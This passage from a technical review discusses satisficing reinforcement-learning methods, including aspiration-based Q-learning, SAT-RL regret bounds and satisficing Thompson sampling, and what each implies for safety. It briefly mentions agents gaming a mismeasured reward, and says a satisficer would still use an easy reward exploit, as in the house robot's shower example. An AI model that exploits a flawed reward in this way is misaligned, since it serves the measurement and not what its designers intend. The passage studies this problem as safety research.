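A later version took its estimates from two separately trained agents, one with a lower fixed $\lambda$ and one with a higher one. A designer could then change the target without retraining, and could in principle add safety criteria for choosing between actions. In the bandit and the boat-racing grid, both agents had reached their final policies after 100,000 training steps, but their estimated values were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling matched subtraction. Accurate values took much longer to learn than the policies did, so this kind of restraint needs extra training.

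The combined method still did poorly in the empty grid, possibly because the agent with the lower $\lambda$ mostly stayed in a corner while the other headed for the exit, so neither learned much about the states in between. The project did not test this explanation. Ordinary DQN, a maximizer, was also unstable in the empty grid, and there was no time to tune its settings. Some of the trouble may therefore come from deep reinforcement learning in general rather than from reward targets.

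All the reported results are average totals. The boat-racing grid comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments for testing safety, but the project did not report whether its agents caused side effects or gamed the reward there. In the discussion of *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a reader suggested that people could inspect a learned policy before using it, since it would no longer change. Someone replied that they agreed for policies simple enough to understand, and suggested that another AI system could try to prove more complex ones unsafe.

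The project's move to planning avoids these problems by assuming that the agent already has a correct model. Dima and colleagues say in a footnote that their planning algorithm is straightforward to adapt to learning. The adaptation may be simple to write down, but the earlier experiments suggest it could be hard to make reliable, because the algorithm's guarantee also depends on accurate values. They also mention earlier work by other researchers in which an agent learns a policy whose average rewards fall within a required region. The guarantee there limits how far the rewards can be from the region after a given number of learning rounds, so learning with such targets is possible in principle.

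### Constant regret with more than one state

Researchers who want faster learning have had more success extending their results to agents that act over many steps. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2025) proves that a learner that aims for a good-enough reward can also have constant satisficing regret in a Markov decision process. The target applies to a policy's long-run average reward, and a policy that meets it adds no regret.

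The target has to apply to whole policies because a good policy may include steps with little reward. For example, a delivery robot earns nothing while it recharges. Michel notes that some tasks have satisfactory policies but none in which every action meets the target. Applying the target to whole policies is sensible for measuring performance, but it means we can infer even less about individual actions from low satisficing regret than we can in a bandit.

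Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's algorithm, SAT-RL, first tries every action in every state several times. With ten states and four actions, it needs at least 440 trials. It also checks that in its estimated model every state can lead to every other. After that it repeats the following steps:

1. Work out the best policy according to the current model.
2. If that policy's estimated average reward meets the target, follow it until the agent has visited every state to which the policy keeps returning.
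3. If it does not, collect more samples of every action in every state.

SAT-RL always follows the policy it currently estimates to be best, and uses the target only to decide whether it has explored enough. At the support desk it would send D whenever D had the highest average so far, as Simple-Sat does. In *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, a proposal for a follow-up project, Ortner acknowledges that the planning parts of these algorithms "simply use optimization". He suggests that finding a merely satisfactory policy could be much faster in large problems. An algorithm that planned this way would no longer always choose the best policy, but its choice among satisfactory policies would depend on how the planner searched.

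SAT-RL's regret has a limit that does not depend on the length of the run, but the limit can be enormous. Let $N$ be the number of states, $K$ the number of actions and $D$ the diameter, which is the expected time to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the quickest policy. With $r^*$ now standing for the best policy's average reward, one of the main terms is of order

$$\frac{K N^2 D^{7/2}}{(r^*-S)^2},$$

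up to logarithmic factors. For ten states, four actions, a diameter of 10 and a target 0.1 below the best average, this is already about 130 million. Another term depends on how long it can take to get between states under a bad policy. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner think that parts of the bound are artefacts of the proof, so the algorithm may do far better in practice. Their main results are proofs, and they do not report experiments alongside them that could show how much better.

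The guarantee also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner explain that this lets the agent recover from any mistake. The assumption is standard in research on regret, because a single wrong step into a trap could otherwise cause losses forever. The proof therefore covers agents whose actions affect their later options, but it excludes permanent shutdown, irreversible damage and any other step that the agent cannot undo.

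All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof counts each exploration step as a loss of 1. This never underestimates the lost reward, but it counts a disastrous trial the same as a useless one, even when the harm is only temporary.

As in bandits, standard regret is also constant if only the best policy meets the target. For targets that may be unreachable, a second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, explores using UCRL2, an existing reward-maximizing algorithm. If no policy meets the target, SAT-UCRL's standard regret grows at about the same rate as UCRL2's.

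Ortner's proposal, for work starting in 2025, would go further in this direction by finding the best policy through a series of rising targets. Its section on research ethics states that the project is theoretical and has no safety-related issues to consider. Because that statement is about research ethics, it is not a claim that satisficing has no bearing on safety, but it does confirm that the project is about learning efficiently.

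### Settling for an easier river

*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) tested good-enough learning with neural networks. It starts from a maximizing algorithm that extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. Van Roy, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the paper on satisficing Thompson sampling.

In each state, the satisficing version looks for a way of acting that requires little information about the true values while limiting the expected squared shortfall from the best action. It has no fixed reward target. A setting called $\beta$ controls the trade-off. With a very high $\beta$, the agent behaves like the original maximizer, and with $\beta$ at zero, it chooses all actions equally often. In between, it may choose an action that is nearly as good as the best and easier to identify.

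Arumugam and colleagues tested the method in two small grids, one with a single goal and one with several goals that gave more reward the farther they were from the start. They also tested it in ConfluenceSwim, an environment with three rivers that the agent could swim up. The river with the strongest current led to the largest reward. Depending on $\beta$, the agent either learned to swim up that river or settled for a smaller reward at the end of an easier one.

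This is better evidence than SELECT's experiments provide that a good-enough learner can end up with a modest reward, and it comes from a task with many steps. But the agent settled for the smaller reward because the larger one was harder to learn to reach. If the largest measured reward is easy to find, as in the house robot's shower, the same agent has no reason to pass it up, because using the exploit would save effort.

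At one value of $\beta$, the agent learned the best behaviour in ConfluenceSwim faster than the original maximizer. This is evidence that the method can speed up learning, though designers have to tune $\beta$ separately for each problem. The experiments measured reward per episode and did not record side effects or test what happens when the measured reward is wrong.

Some newer work also uses satisficing to improve performance. *Adaptive, Satisficing Exploration* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, builds on another satisficing algorithm and adjusts its tolerance during learning, so that satisfactory policies become steps toward the best one. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) notes that people who demonstrate a task often aim for an acceptable result instead of the best one. Its agents learn to exceed the demonstrators' standards, with no upper limit on the agents' reward.
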